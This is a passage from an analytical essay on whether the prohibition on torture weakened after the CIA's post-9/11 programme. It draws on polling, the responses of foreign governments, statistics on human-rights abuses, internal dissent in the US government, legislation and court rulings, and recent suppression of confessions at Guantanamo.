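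The Senate committee's report changed few minds. The share of Americans who said torture was never justified was 22 percent in April 2014 and 24 percent after publication, according to YouGov's *Most Americans think torture can be justified*. The committee had argued at length that the CIA's methods failed, but 56 percent believed they had helped to prevent attacks, according to Pew Research Center's *About Half See CIA Interrogation Methods as Justified* (2014). People who followed the news very closely were somewhat more likely than others to call the methods justified. Still, most of the techniques YouGov asked about remained unpopular. Only sleep deprivation won majority approval, and 45 percent called waterboarding unacceptable while 35 percent accepted it.

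Support for torture reached its highest recorded level during the 2016 presidential campaign, when Donald Trump was promising to bring back waterboarding. TIME reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,976 people in which 63 percent said that torture was often or sometimes acceptable to get information, and 15 percent said never. The online poll began on 22 March, the day terrorists bombed Brussels. Ten months later, Pew Research Center's *Americans divided in views of use of torture in U.S. anti-terror efforts* (2017) reported an even split, with 48 percent saying that some circumstances made torture acceptable and 49 percent saying that none did. The two polls' questions differed too much to show that support had fallen.

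Those figures are now almost ten years old, and recent polls have covered related subjects. In late 2025, 29 percent of Americans supported using the military to kill suspected drug traffickers "without a judge or court being involved", while 51 percent opposed it, according to Outside the Beltway's *Americans Ambivalent on Extrajudicial Killing*. Unlike most poll questions about torture, that one drew attention to the lack of legal process. In YouGov's *Foreign Policy and the Military* (2025), 54 percent thought that members of the armed forces should refuse an order they believed illegal, and 22 percent thought they should follow it. Neither result shows what Americans think about torture today, and a new attack could quickly change their views.

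### Can arguments change people's minds?

Experiments can test whether legal arguments reduce support for torture by giving randomly chosen groups different information before asking the same question. Wallace's *International Law and Public Attitudes Toward Torture* (2013) used national surveys and found that international legal commitments reduced support. Precise rules and enforcement by outsiders made more difference than whether a commitment was formally binding. In a similar experiment, Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg (2016) told people that torture violated international or constitutional law, and support did not fall by a statistically significant amount. Legal arguments may therefore have some effect on public opinion, but it is probably modest and depends on how they are presented.

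Most people don't believe arguments that torture fails. Ron Hassner, who also wrote the study of the Spanish Inquisition, ran two survey experiments for *Persuasive and Unpersuasive Critiques of Torture* (2022), and the great majority of his respondents rejected the practical case against torture. This fits the 2014 polls and supports Hassner's advice that opponents of torture rely on moral arguments.

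### Did opinion lead or follow?

Public demand for torture cannot explain the policy. In late November 2001, CIA lawyers were already drafting a defence for officers who tortured. That same month, a *Christian Science Monitor* poll found that 66 percent of Americans could not envision supporting the torture of suspects. The approvals of August 2002 were secret, so voters could not have rewarded anyone for them. Fear of another attack may well have made officials feel that the public would forgive nearly anything except failure to prevent one, but polls about torture don't measure that.

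Officials might also have misjudged the public. In 2008, Gronke and colleagues asked 1,000 people what they thought of torture and what they thought the average American believed. The 15 percent who said torture was often justified thought that more than a third of the country agreed with them, while the 29 percent who said it was never justified judged public opinion most accurately. Gronke and colleagues suggest that Dick Cheney and others also overestimated public support for torture. But they had no survey data on officials, and officials who felt sure of public support would have had less reason to hide the programme.

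There is better evidence that opinion followed leaders and parties. The first majority in favor of torture appeared in June 2009, after Cheney had returned to public life to defend the interrogations and a Democratic president had banned them. Gronke and colleagues think supporting torture had become a way to show party loyalty, much as support for the death penalty signals toughness on crime. By 2011, Pew Research Center found that 71 percent of Republicans considered torture at least sometimes justified, compared with 45 percent of Democrats.

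This explains the gap between the parties better than it explains the overall rise in support. Support for torture in Pew's polls had already reached 48 percent in November 2007, long before Cheney's campaign. In a 2016 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 53 percent of Democrats said torture was often or sometimes justified, although their party's president had opposed it for seven years. Fear of attacks and the belief that the methods had worked probably also contributed, but timing alone cannot separate these influences.

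Many people held no fixed view on torture and answered according to what the question brought to mind, so the polls made the country look more firmly divided into supporters and opponents than it was. But faulty wording cannot explain why support rose in a poll series that used the same wording throughout.

Eric Posner, replying to *How Norms Die*, called the polls the best evidence for Kutz's view that the norm is probably dead. But the polls are weak evidence about whether the norm still binds officials. HuffPost reports that only 66 percent of Americans in a 1999 survey for the Red Cross had heard of the Geneva Conventions, yet military interrogators were then learning those rules as part of their job. Kutz credits training, professional pride and fear of prosecution with holding officials to the ban, and none of these depends on most voters agreeing with it. Even among troops serving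 in Iraq in 2006, 61 percent of Marines and 64 percent of soldiers rejected torture as a way to gather information, and majorities rejected it even when it would save a comrade's life.

Public and official commitment to the torture ban can move in opposite directions. Ryder McKeown, who wrote *Norm regress*, had once thought the Bush administration less committed to the ban than the public was. By December 2014, when he commented on the Opinio Juris post *Is the “Norm” Against Torture Dying (At Least in the U.S.)?*, he thought the positions had reversed. The post itself inferred from the polls that prosecutions over the CIA programme were unlikely. Officials are still bound by the ban when public support for it is weak, but they face less political risk if they break it.

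## Did the prohibition weaken in other countries?

The torture ban binds every state, so its strength also depended on how other governments responded to the American programme. Schmidt and Sikkink found that some copied it, some helped with it, some ignored it and some resisted it. They found no government that praised torture or said the ban no longer applied, but some of the less democratic states that had helped the CIA became more repressive afterwards.

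### Treaties and reservations

No government left the treaties, though some might have if American conduct had made the ban look optional. Over forty more countries ratified the Convention against Torture after 2000, bringing the total to 162 by 2017. About forty states had still not joined, but half of them were small island states, many with few officials to spare for treaty work.

The conditions that new members attached are less reassuring. Ten new members refused to recognize the competence of the Committee against Torture. Only five of the first 120 or so members had done so, so the share rose from about 4 percent to almost a quarter. Four countries also rejected the Convention's definition of torture where it conflicted with their own constitutions or laws. Schmidt and Sikkink suggest that these countries may have used the American reservation as cover and copied its wording. But the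 United States entered that reservation in 1994, so this would not be an effect of the interrogation policy. Countries that join a treaty late are also more likely to be reluctant.

Other governments became less tolerant of such reservations. Few had objected to them before 2000, but 26 countries lodged formal objections afterwards. A mainly European group challenged reservations by ten states, including Pakistan, Vietnam and the United States. Qatar withdrew its reservations, perhaps in response.

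Governments also opened themselves to more outside scrutiny. Two had issued standing invitations to the United Nations' human rights investigators by 1999, 32 by 2001 and 117 by 2017. By 2011, 61 states had ratified an additional protocol to the Convention, and 38 had set up national bodies to monitor compliance with it. But issuing an invitation takes little effort, and a government that tortures can do it. These numbers are therefore weak evidence of how governments treated prisoners, though they are good evidence of what governments thought they should say publicly.

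### What governments told American diplomats

To find out what officials said in private, Schmidt and Sikkink studied the 251,287 State Department cables that WikiLeaks released in 2010 and 2011. More than two-thirds date from 2004 to 2008, when the controversy was at its height. The collection has no top-secret documents, covers some countries much better than others, and contains only what American diplomats chose to write down.

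The closest allies of the United States were the first to object, and they did so quietly. Between August 2002 and August 2003, Dutch officials raised the treatment of prisoners at Guantanamo in every discussion of human rights with the United States. American policy did not change, and by 2004 many European officials were so frustrated that they avoided the subject in formal meetings. The European Union made no public statement until December 2006, three months after Bush had acknowledged the secret prisons, and that statement was an opaque passage in a longer document. Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, was blunter. He told the American ambassador in January 2006 that "No one is outside the law", and followed up with a formal diplomatic note.

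Several allies also limited their cooperation:

- **The Netherlands** delayed sending troops to Afghanistan for nearly two and a half years, because ministers feared that prisoners captured by Dutch forces would end up at Guantanamo. It later made its own agreement with the Afghan government to guarantee access to prisoners it handed over, as did Britain, Canada and Denmark.
- **Finland's** parliament put off ratifying an extradition treaty between the European Union and the United States until 2007.
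- **Britain** began requiring the American embassy to request permission for every intelligence flight that passed through the country.
- **Ireland** reinterpreted its legal arrangements to justify searching American military aircraft at Shannon airport.

Self-interest explains much of this resistance. Keith McBean, an Irish foreign ministry official, warned in 2004 that if a plane carrying prisoners stopped at Shannon, government lawyers might conclude that Ireland itself had violated the torture conventions. Schmidt and Sikkink conclude that governments resisted most where officials expected courts or voters to hold them responsible. But governments that resisted often also helped the CIA programme. Britain and Canada actively assisted it, and Denmark, Finland and Ireland let its aircraft stop on their territory.

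Other governments used the United States as an excuse. In 2004 a European Union official said that Sudan had borrowed the American idea of "illegal combatants" to justify some of its actions. Two years later Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, cited American behaviour when he refused to let UN peacekeepers into Darfur. The Gambia, which had helped the CIA move two prisoners in 2002, tortured some of those arrested after an alleged coup attempt in 2006. When an American official complained, the speaker of the national assembly, Belinda Bidwell, replied that "the world is different since 9/11" and compared her government's policies to Guantanamo. After a coup attempt in Comoros in 2014, officials described what they had done to prisoners as "enhanced interrogation techniques".

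Schmidt and Sikkink say that such governments often found new excuses for old practices, and did not always torture more as a result. But the excuses made it harder for the United States to press others on human rights. In December 2007, Patrick Kennedy, a member of Congress, threatened to send Syria's foreign minister a letter protesting at the jailing of opposition figures. The minister suggested sending one back about Abu Ghraib, Guantanamo and American "flying prisons".

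Many governments that tortured also condemned the United States for doing it. China's foreign ministry called on Washington in 2006 to treat the Guantanamo prisoners in line with international law. In a UN debate the following year, China, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Cuba argued that the United States had no standing to criticize others. Syria had interrogated prisoners for the CIA. These governments were trying to deflect criticism, but a charge of hypocrisy works only if the audience accepts the rule, and none of them argued that torture was acceptable.

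In 2014, the political scientist Vincent Keating reached a similar conclusion from public statements, finding that the Bush administration had failed to win other states over to its position. This may be partly because the administration challenged the ban covertly. American officials kept insisting that the United States did not torture, so they never openly proposed an exception that other governments could endorse.

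### Inquiries and judgments in Europe

In late 2005 newspapers reported that the CIA had run secret prisons in eastern Europe. The European Parliament and the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organization, soon opened inquiries. In 2006 and 2007 they published evidence that Poland and Romania had hosted prisons and that other states, including Germany, Britain, Spain and Italy, had been complicit. Neither body could prosecute anyone, and officials in those countries dismissed the findings as inaccurate. Activists, academics and lawyers then pieced together flight records and documents obtained under freedom-of-information laws, and this evidence also connected Lithuania to the programme.

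Their work led to cases before the European Court of Human Rights. The court has no jurisdiction over the United States, so former prisoners brought cases against the European governments that had helped it. In 2012 the court's Grand Chamber ruled unanimously against Macedonia. It found that a CIA team's treatment of Khaled El-Masri at Skopje airport "amounted to torture", and that Macedonia had exposed him to further abuse by handing him over. The court also held that Poland had illegally let the CIA run a secret prison on its territory in 2002 and 2003, and ordered Poland to pay $250,000 to Abu Zubaydah and Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri. By 2018 it had issued similar rulings against Italy, Romania and Lithuania.

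Criminal prosecutions had much less success. In November 2009 an Italian court convicted 23 Americans, in their absence, and two Italians of kidnapping an Egyptian man in Milan. The CIA had sent him to Egypt, where interrogators tortured him. Schmidt and Sikkink describe this as the only successful criminal prosecution of American officials. A Swiss court dismissed an investigation into CIA flights, and cases in France and Germany against Donald Rumsfeld and George Tenet failed. The United States obstructed or failed to cooperate with proceedings in France, Spain and Italy.

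The European judgments came years after the abuse and penalized European governments that had helped the CIA, not the CIA itself. They also did little for the men still in American custody. *Regime of torture* (Blakeley and Price, 2024) points out that the United States continues to hold former CIA prisoners at Guantanamo, although the Convention against Torture entitles victims to redress and rehabilitation. But the rulings established that a member of the Council of Europe can be held liable for helping another country torture. A European government asked to help now has a strong legal reason to refuse.

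Elections may also help explain this. *The Political Costs of Abusing Human Rights* (2021), published by Political Violence at a Glance, reports research finding that governments suffered politically when their part in the CIA programme came out. Left-of-centre governments in democracies suffered most, probably because their supporters had expected them to protect civil liberties. But governments lose elections for many reasons, so the effect of one scandal is hard to isolate.

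### How rulings can change the ban

Lesch argues that the American violations helped develop the norm, much as the Greek ones had, because the Committee against Torture had to rule on them. The Committee, a body of ten elected experts that cannot issue binding decisions, reviewed the United States in 2006. It examined the American government's report and more than 3,000 pages from non-governmental organizations. It then rejected the American interpretation of the Convention and called on the United States to give up methods such as waterboarding, sexual humiliation and the use of dogs to frighten prisoners.

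Two years later the Committee turned its conclusions into guidance for all members of the treaty, called General Comment No. 2. It stated that:

- no threat of terrorism or armed conflict justifies torture;
- the Convention applies wherever a state has control in practice, as well as on its legal territory;
- the duty to prevent lesser ill-treatment largely coincides with the duty to prevent torture, and emergencies do not suspend it.

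The Committee was answering arguments that American and Israeli officials had used. It had issued only one general comment before, and Lesch finds that discussion of this one picked up only in 2006, because of the American violations and continuing disputes with Israel. The UN General Assembly cited the comment in its 2008 resolution on torture, and the European Court of Human Rights has since cited it in five decisions. The US State Department sought to deny the comment any legal effect in a detailed published critique.

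Rulings can also make a norm less clear. In 1976 the European Commission of Human Rights, which then heard cases first, found that Britain's five methods in Northern Ireland were torture. The European court disagreed in 1978, reserving the word for treatment that deserved a "special stigma". An Israeli commission relied on the court's judgment in 1987 to defend "moderate physical pressure", and Bybee later cited it too. Lesch notes that British forces used the five methods again in the early 2000s.

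Lesch makes a good case that the American violations left the written rule clearer, though a clearer rule does not necessarily mean less torture.

### Did torture increase?

To measure torture itself, Schmidt and Sikkink used scores from the CIRI Human Rights Data Project, which rates each country every year from reports by Amnesty International and the State Department. A score of 2 means no reported torture, and 0 means systematic torture. (Their 2019 article reverses the scale, but the figures below follow the original.) Worldwide, most of the worsening between 1981 and 2011 happened before 1990, while the United States was promoting the ban. The average score changed little after 2000.

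A worldwide average could hide changes among the CIA's partners. In 2013 the Open Society Justice Initiative, a legal advocacy group, reported that 53 countries and Hong Kong had assisted the programme. Thirteen of the countries only allowed flights or stopovers. Schmidt and Sikkink treat the other forty as active partners, which helped to kidnap suspects, hosted secret prisons or tortured prisoners for the CIA. Between 1998 and 2000 these forty had an average torture score of 0.67, compared with 0.65 for other countries, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After they began working with the CIA, between 2001 and 2005, their scores worsened relative to those of other countries.

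Schmidt and Sikkink consider two explanations. The first is that publicity about the programme may have led monitors to look harder at the CIA's partners and so report more torture. Schmidt and Sikkink think this unlikely because the Council of Europe's 2007 inquiry exposed European governments, whereas the jump in torture scores in 2006 and 2007 came almost entirely from countries outside Europe, such as Algeria, Jordan, Malaysia and Yemen. They favour the second explanation, that working with the CIA gave governments a "green light" for abuse. Their objection to the first is reasonable but not decisive, since monitors could have been watching counterterrorism in those countries more closely for other reasons.

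Schmidt and Sikkink tested the pattern more rigorously in *Partners in Crime*, a companion study of 168 countries from 1992 to 2011. They compared the change in partners' scores after joining the programme with the change in other countries' scores over the same period. If the partners' average fell by 0.3 and the others' by 0.1, for example, the estimated effect would be a fall of 0.2. This method accounts for lasting differences between countries and for trends that affect all of them. They also adjusted for civil wars, terrorist attacks, democracy, wealth, American military aid and several other factors.

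The twelve democratic partners showed no significant worsening. For the 28 autocratic ones, the results depend on the type of abuse, as Schmidt and Sikkink (2018), in *Supplementary Materials to “Partners in Crime”*, report:

| Score (lower means more abuse) | Scale | Estimated change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four abuses combined | 0–8 | −0.290 | 0.146 |
| Disappearances | 0–2 | −0.144 | 0.060 |
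| Political imprisonment | 0–2 | −0.119 | 0.066 |
| Extrajudicial killing | 0–2 | −0.055 | 0.067 |
| Torture | 0–2 | +0.004 | 0.045 |

The changes in the combined score and in disappearances are statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The change in political imprisonment is significant only at the looser 10 percent level, and Schmidt and Sikkink suspect that it came largely from improvements in other countries. The estimated change in torture is practically zero. The 2019 article describes a rise in torture among the CIA's partners based on a graph, but this more careful test does not support that claim. Schmidt and Sikkink acknowledge in a footnote to the 2018 study that disappearances and political imprisonment may explain the overall result.

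The score may be too crude to detect an increase in torture. It has only three values, and a country already at 0 cannot fall further even if its police torture more prisoners. The worldwide average was about 0.65, so many countries were at or near the bottom of the scale.

The increase in disappearances fits the partners' work with the CIA, which was largely to seize people, hide them and move them across borders. Schmidt and Sikkink call this "learning by doing". Kenya, Somalia, Djibouti and Ethiopia all began helping the CIA in 2002 or 2003. For the five years before 2002, the reports Schmidt and Sikkink consulted accused only Ethiopia's government of making people disappear. But in 2007 Kenya sent Somalia 85 refugees suspected of terrorist links. Ethiopian authorities took custody of them there and moved them to Ethiopia. Their families, their embassies and the Red Cross could not contact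 them, and their captors tortured many of them. The CIA had also paid Somali warlords to kidnap suspects, which created what the International Crisis Group called a "small industry in abductions".

Even for disappearances, the study cannot prove that the CIA programme was the cause. Before 2001, the partners resembled other countries in wealth, democracy, armed conflict and human rights, though they had larger populations. But a government already planning to crack down on its opponents might have been more willing to work with the CIA, and would have become more repressive anyway. Political Violence at Glance's *Security-Civil Liberties Trade-offs* (2018) suggests that some partners already shared the American outlook, since Britain, Poland and Romania had abstained with the United States in a 1999 UN vote on human rights and terrorism. But all three are democracies, so their votes reveal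 little about the autocracies where repression grew.

Schmidt and Sikkink could rule out a simpler error, that the scores worsened only because monitors' reports described the CIA's own prisoners. They searched the reports for the names of 136 known prisoners. When they removed the 48 annual country scores that could have been affected, the results stayed much the same.

There is no good evidence that American policy increased torture worldwide. When Schmidt and Sikkink compared the years before 2004 with those from 2004 on, no measure showed a statistically significant worsening. An index by the political scientist Christopher Fariss, which adjusts for monitors' rising standards, showed governments treating people better. But torture remained common, and Amnesty International reported in 2014 that 141 countries practised it. Many of them had done so long before 2001. Schmidt and Sikkink's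 torture scores end in 2011, so they cannot show whether Donald Trump's 2016 promise to bring back waterboarding encouraged other governments to torture.

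## Who resisted the policy, and how far was the prohibition restored?

Resistance inside the American government began in the spring of 2002, before the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) had approved any of the CIA's methods. Over the next seven years, FBI agents, military lawyers, journalists, judges and members of Congress all challenged the policy. Several won concessions, though the Bush administration usually recovered part of what it had given up. President Obama ended the CIA programme in 2009, and a 2015 statute made it much harder to restart, but almost nobody who designed or approved the programme faced legal consequences.

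### Refusal inside the government

The two FBI agents who first questioned Abu Zubaydah were still at the secret site when the CIA's interrogators took over. Jaffer (2008), a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), writes that an FBI agent told CIA personnel that the methods used on one prisoner were "borderline torture". One of the agents at the site also complained to FBI headquarters. In August 2002 Pasquale D'Amuro, who ran the FBI's counterterrorism division, recommended that the FBI stay out of joint interrogations that used methods its own rules prohibited. Robert Mueller, the FBI director, agreed.

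*Statement of Glenn A. Fine* (Fine, 2008), the Senate testimony of the Justice Department's inspector general, reports D'Amuro's reasons. He thought that building rapport had worked with al-Qaeda members before, and that prisoners under enough pressure would say whatever they thought would stop it. He also thought the methods were wrong and helped al-Qaeda's propaganda. He complained that nobody had planned for an "end game", since even a military tribunal would have some standard for admitting evidence.

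Fine's office surveyed more than 1,000 FBI employees who had served in Guantanamo, Afghanistan or Iraq, and found that the vast majority had kept to the Bureau's rules. Training and professional habit evidently kept agents within those rules, but did little for prisoners in other agencies' custody. In late 2002 agents at Guantanamo objected to the military's plan for interrogating Muhammad al-Qahtani, who officials suspected had been sent to join the September 11 hijackers. The military went ahead anyway. Interrogators questioned him for 20 hours at a time, led him around on a dog leash and stripped him in front of a woman. Fine found no evidence that the FBI's concerns had influenced Pentagon policy. A Justice Department lawyer, David Nahmias, told investigators that the Pentagon "always won" because it controlled the sites and the prisoners.

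The FBI's own resistance was incomplete. In late 2002 a few FBI and Justice Department officials proposed giving al-Qahtani the treatment the CIA had used on Abu Zubaydah. The two whom investigators interviewed said they did not know what that treatment was. The Pentagon opposed the idea. Until May 2004, after the Abu Ghraib photographs appeared, the FBI had no rule on what agents should do if they saw other agencies abusing prisoners. Leahy (2008), in *Comment Of Senator Patrick Leahy*, complained that Mueller had not been forthcoming when the Senate questioned him that month, and thought a fuller answer might have brought a congressional investigation sooner.

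Alberto Mora, the Navy's general counsel, got further. He had no responsibility for interrogations at Guantanamo, and learned of the abuse only because the Naval Criminal Investigative Service (NCIS) reported to him. On 17 December 2002 its director told Mora what NCIS agents had heard, and said they would not take part even if ordered to. Mora (2004) describes what followed in *Statement for the Record*. An NCIS psychologist, Michael Gelles, warned him of "force drift", in which interrogators who rely on force come to believe that more of it must work better. For example, if a prisoner being made to stand for hours decides to lie down, getting him up again will probably take force. Army lawyers told Mora that they had tried to stop the policy and had been advised not to question it further.

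On 20 December Mora took his objections to William Haynes, the Defense Department's general counsel, who had recommended the methods to Donald Rumsfeld. Mora asked whether "deprivation of light" could mean a month in a dark cell, and whether exploiting a phobia could mean shutting a man in a coffin. Haynes denied that the methods were torture but promised to think about the objections. Mora went on holiday believing that busy people had made a mistake and would fix it. When he learned on 6 January that the abuse was continuing, he began to suspect that it was deliberate policy and looked for allies in the Pentagon.

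On 15 January he gave Haynes an unsigned memo that described the interrogations as "at worst, torture", and said he would sign it that afternoon unless the Pentagon suspended the methods. Rumsfeld suspended them the same day, according to Jane Mayer's book *The Dark Side*, which 911plus quotes. The threat probably worked because a signed memo would have been a record that a senior lawyer had warned of a crime, and anyone who kept using the methods would have found it harder to claim good faith.

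The victory was partial. The Pentagon set up a working group to review interrogation methods, and John Yoo wrote his permissive March 2003 opinion for it. In April, Rumsfeld approved a new list of 24 techniques, which was milder than the old one. The New York Times' *Senior Pentagon lawyer wrote DoD officials could be prosecuted for torture* reports that senior uniformed lawyers in every service also objected sharply to the policy.

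### Goldsmith's withdrawals

As head of OLC from October 2003, Jack Goldsmith could withdraw the office's opinions, which Mora could not do. That December he told the Pentagon to stop relying on Yoo's March opinion. The Abu Ghraib photographs became public four months later, so public scandal cannot explain his decision. But he also advised that the 24 techniques were lawful, according to a later Justice Department letter that the blog Emptywheel (2010) reproduces.

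Publicity played a larger part in the withdrawal of Jay Bybee's general opinion. The *Washington Post* put the opinion online on 13 June 2004, according to a draft of the Justice Department's ethics report, and Goldsmith withdrew it that month. He says he resigned at the same time partly so that the White House could not reverse his decision without appearing to have forced him out.

Goldsmith withdrew only part of the earlier legal advice. In a letter of 7 July 2004, OLC reminded the CIA of the conditions attached to nine of the ten techniques it had approved in August 2002, all except waterboarding (Justice Department, 2004). The CIA had therefore lost the general legal theory but kept permission for most of its methods, and by May 2005 it had new opinions that also covered waterboarding.

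### What publicity changed

Photographs had more effect than written reports. The *Washington Post* reported harsh treatment of prisoners on 26 December 2002, and Mora took the article as proof that the story was leaking out, but the policy continued. The photographs of April 2004 made the subject impossible to avoid. Documents that the ACLU then obtained under the Freedom of Information Act revealed the FBI agents' complaints, which led Congress to ask for the inspector general's investigation, according to the ACLU's *Justice Department Office of the Inspector General Review of the FBI's Involvement* (2008). The agents' refusal had not changed the policy in 2002, but the complaints they recorded helped its critics later.

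By the time the *Washington Post* reported on the CIA's European prisons in November 2005, Senator John McCain, whom North Vietnamese captors had tortured, was close to getting a new law through Congress.

### Congress and the Supreme Court

The Detainee Treatment Act, which Bush signed in December 2005, limited interrogators in military facilities to the methods in the Army Field Manual and banned cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of anyone in American custody anywhere in the world. The rule for military facilities worked fairly well. A new manual, issued in September 2006, put more emphasis on rapport and specifically prohibited nudity, waterboarding and mock executions.

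The CIA was exempted from the first rule after Dick Cheney lobbied for this, according to the online magazine Jadaliyya. The second rule applied to the CIA, but OLC had already advised the agency in May that its techniques were not cruel, inhuman or degrading. The Act also gave interrogators the good-faith defence described earlier and restricted Guantanamo prisoners' access to the courts. Bush added a signing statement reserving his powers as commander in chief. Bybee's opinion had also relied on those powers.

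The Supreme Court's decision in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld*, on 29 June 2006, did more to unsettle the CIA, although the case was not about interrogation. Salim Hamdan, Osama bin Laden's driver, had challenged the military commission that was going to try him. The Court ruled for him and held that Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions, which bans cruel treatment and torture, applied to the conflict with al-Qaeda. Bush had decided the opposite in 2002. At the time, the War Crimes Act made any violation of Common Article 3 a federal crime, so the ruling exposed CIA interrogators and their superiors to prosecution. Ten weeks later Bush announced that he had moved the agency's remaining prisoners to Guantanamo.

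Congress removed much of that exposure in October. The Military Commissions Act of 2006 narrowed which violations of Common Article 3 counted as crimes and backdated the change to 1997. It also let military commissions admit some coerced statements and left the president to interpret the Geneva Conventions' lesser prohibitions.

Bush used that power on 20 July 2007. The White House's *EO 13440* accepted that Common Article 3 applied to CIA detention, but declared that a programme meeting the order's conditions complied with it. Bush's interpretation was to be "authoritative for all purposes as a matter of United States law". The New York Sun covered the order under the headline *Bush Revives CIA Terror Interrogation Program*. On the day of the order, OLC approved six techniques, including prolonged sleep deprivation but not waterboarding. A Justice Department briefing stressed that the military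 would remain under the Army's manual.

After the revival, the CIA used the techniques on only one more prisoner, Muhammad Rahim, for the last time in November 2007. But Bush still defended the agency's freedom to use them, and in March 2008 he vetoed a bill that would have restricted the agency to the techniques in the Army's manual.

### The reversal

Barack Obama reversed the policy on 22 January 2009, two days after taking office. Obama (2009), in *Executive Order 13491*, revoked the 2007 order and made four main changes:

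- Every agency had to use only the methods listed in the Army Field Manual when questioning prisoners in armed conflicts. The FBI and other law enforcement agencies could also continue their own non-coercive methods.
- The CIA had to close its detention facilities and could not open new ones, except for places that held people briefly.
- The Red Cross had to receive notice of, and timely access to, every prisoner held in an armed conflict.
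- Interrogators could no longer rely on anything the Justice Department had written about interrogation law between 11 September 2001 and 20 January 2009.

The last change went furthest because it cancelled all the legal advice without arguing over each opinion. But the cancellation applied "unless the Attorney General with appropriate consultation provides further guidance", and any later president could revoke the order.

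Congress made the most important part permanent in November 2015. McCain and Dianne Feinstein, who had led the Senate's investigation of the CIA, added a section to the annual defence bill that restricts all agencies to the Army's manual when they question prisoners in armed conflicts. The section also requires regular reviews to keep force and threats of force out of the manual. The government must publish any revision thirty days before it takes effect, so a secret list of techniques like the one from 2002 would now be plainly illegal.

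The statute guarantees the Red Cross access to prisoners but, unlike Obama's order, does not bar the CIA from running prisons. It also relies on a manual that critics consider too permissive in places. An appendix to the manual allows interrogators to isolate certain prisoners and limit them to four hours of sleep a day.

Donald Trump's first administration soon tested these protections. In January 2017 newspapers published a draft executive order that would have revoked Obama's order and asked officials whether to restart a CIA programme. The draft identified the 2015 statute as an obstacle. According to Jadaliyya, Trump's defence secretary, James Mattis, had also told him that cigarettes and drinks worked better than waterboarding. Members of Congress and national security officials objected, and Trump never issued the order. Schmidt and Sikkink wrote in 2019 that he had not yet implemented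 a torture policy.

The statute probably mattered most, because the other obstacles depended on particular people staying in their jobs or keeping their views. But the test was mild, because Trump was acting on a campaign promise and his officials in 2017 faced nothing like the fear of September 2001.

### Who answered for it

Obama said he preferred to look forward, but his attorney general, Eric Holder, asked a federal prosecutor, John Durham, to examine cases in which interrogators might have gone beyond OLC's guidance. Durham reviewed the treatment of 101 prisoners and opened full criminal investigations into two deaths, including the one at COBALT. In August 2012 Holder closed both without charges, saying that the admissible evidence would not be enough to convict anyone. Durham had already declined to charge anyone for destroying the CIA's videotapes of interrogations. His inquiry covered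 only unauthorized conduct, so it did not extend to the people who designed or approved the programme.

The Americans who went to prison for abusing prisoners were mostly junior soldiers from Abu Ghraib. A jury also convicted David Passaro, a CIA contractor, of assaulting an Afghan prisoner who later died, but the assault was not part of the secret programme. John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer who had publicly confirmed the waterboarding of Abu Zubaydah, went to prison in 2013 for revealing a colleague's identity to a reporter.

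Prosecutors have never used the federal torture statute against anyone involved in the CIA programme, though they have used it against others. In April 2025 a jury in Denver convicted Michael Correa, a former Gambian soldier, of torturing people suspected of involvement in a 2006 coup plot.

Former prisoners did badly in American civil courts. The government argued that trials would expose state secrets, and judges dismissed Khaled El-Masri's case on that ground in 2007, five years before he won in Europe. In 2010 a federal appeals court voted six to five to dismiss, on the same ground, a suit against a company accused of arranging CIA flights.

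Plaintiffs have had more success suing contractors. The CIA's contract psychologists, Mitchell and Jessen, settled in 2017 with two former prisoners and the family of the man who died at COBALT. By then the Senate's report had made public much of what a trial would have covered. In November 2024 a jury ordered CACI, which had supplied interrogators to Abu Ghraib, to pay three Iraqis $42 million, and the company appealed.

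Many officials involved in the programme continued their careers. Gina Haspel, whom Schmidt and Sikkink describe as deeply involved, became director of the CIA in 2018. Steven Bradbury, who signed the 2005 opinions, became deputy secretary of transportation in 2025. Involvement did hurt some careers, since the Senate never confirmed Bradbury as head of OLC and Haynes failed to win a judgeship. But this record would do little to discourage an official today from relying on a doubtful legal opinion.

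### Coerced confessions at Guantanamo

D'Amuro's warning about the "end game" has proved accurate. Prosecutors knew that they could not use what prisoners had told the CIA, so in early 2007 FBI and military agents questioned the men again at Guantanamo. Prosecutors called the results "clean". Since 2023, military judges have rejected five of these confessions and admitted none, according to Lawdragon's *Sept. 11 Judge Suppresses Final FBI Confession* (2026):

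| Defendant | Ruling | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri | August 2023 | Upheld on appeal in January 2025 |
| Ammar al-Baluchi | April 2025 | Government appeal pending |
| Khalid Sheikh Mohammed | August 2026 | Prosecutors chose not to appeal |
| Mustafa al-Hawsawi | About the start of October 2026 | Prosecutors filed no notice of appeal |
| Walid bin Attash | 7 October 2026 | No decision on an appeal yet |

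Al-Nashiri is accused of planning the 2000 bombing of the warship USS *Cole*, and the other four are defendants in the September 11 case.

The rulings have different legal grounds. In al-Nashiri's case, the judge found that the 2007 statements derived from earlier torture, although agents had not used torture to obtain them, as Lawfare explains. In al-Baluchi's case, the judge found that the CIA had tortured him. Lawdragon (2025) reports evidence that interrogators questioned him more than 1,110 times at five secret sites.

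Lieutenant Colonel Michael Schrama, who made the three latest rulings, asked only whether the statements were voluntary. In Mohammed's case, Schrama noted that the FBI had questioned the defendant in a former CIA prison at Guantanamo, only four months after he left the agency's custody. Agents had not told him that his statements to the CIA could not be used against him. Schrama wrote that the interviews "did not represent a genuine break from his past treatment" (quoted in Lawdragon, 2026).

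Schrama described the abuse as extraordinary but did not call it torture, which does not necessarily mean he doubted that it was. The Military Commissions Trial Judiciary's *Mr. Mohammad's Motion to Suppress Letterhead Memorandum Statements* (2026) records that Mohammed's lawyers had argued only that his statements were involuntary and had reserved their torture claim for later. Prosecutors did not dispute the facts of his treatment.

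These judgments give the ban practical force, because the government has lost what its lead prosecutor called its best evidence against Mohammed. But they came very late, and they protect the fairness of a trial without compensating the prisoner or punishing anyone. Mohammed's trial will not start before June 2028, almost 27 years after the attacks. He and two others agreed to plead guilty in 2024, but the defence secretary withdrew from the agreements, and the Supreme Court refused to revive them in October 2026, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court rejects effort to revive Khalid Sheikh Mohammed plea deal* (2026).

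### Sending people elsewhere

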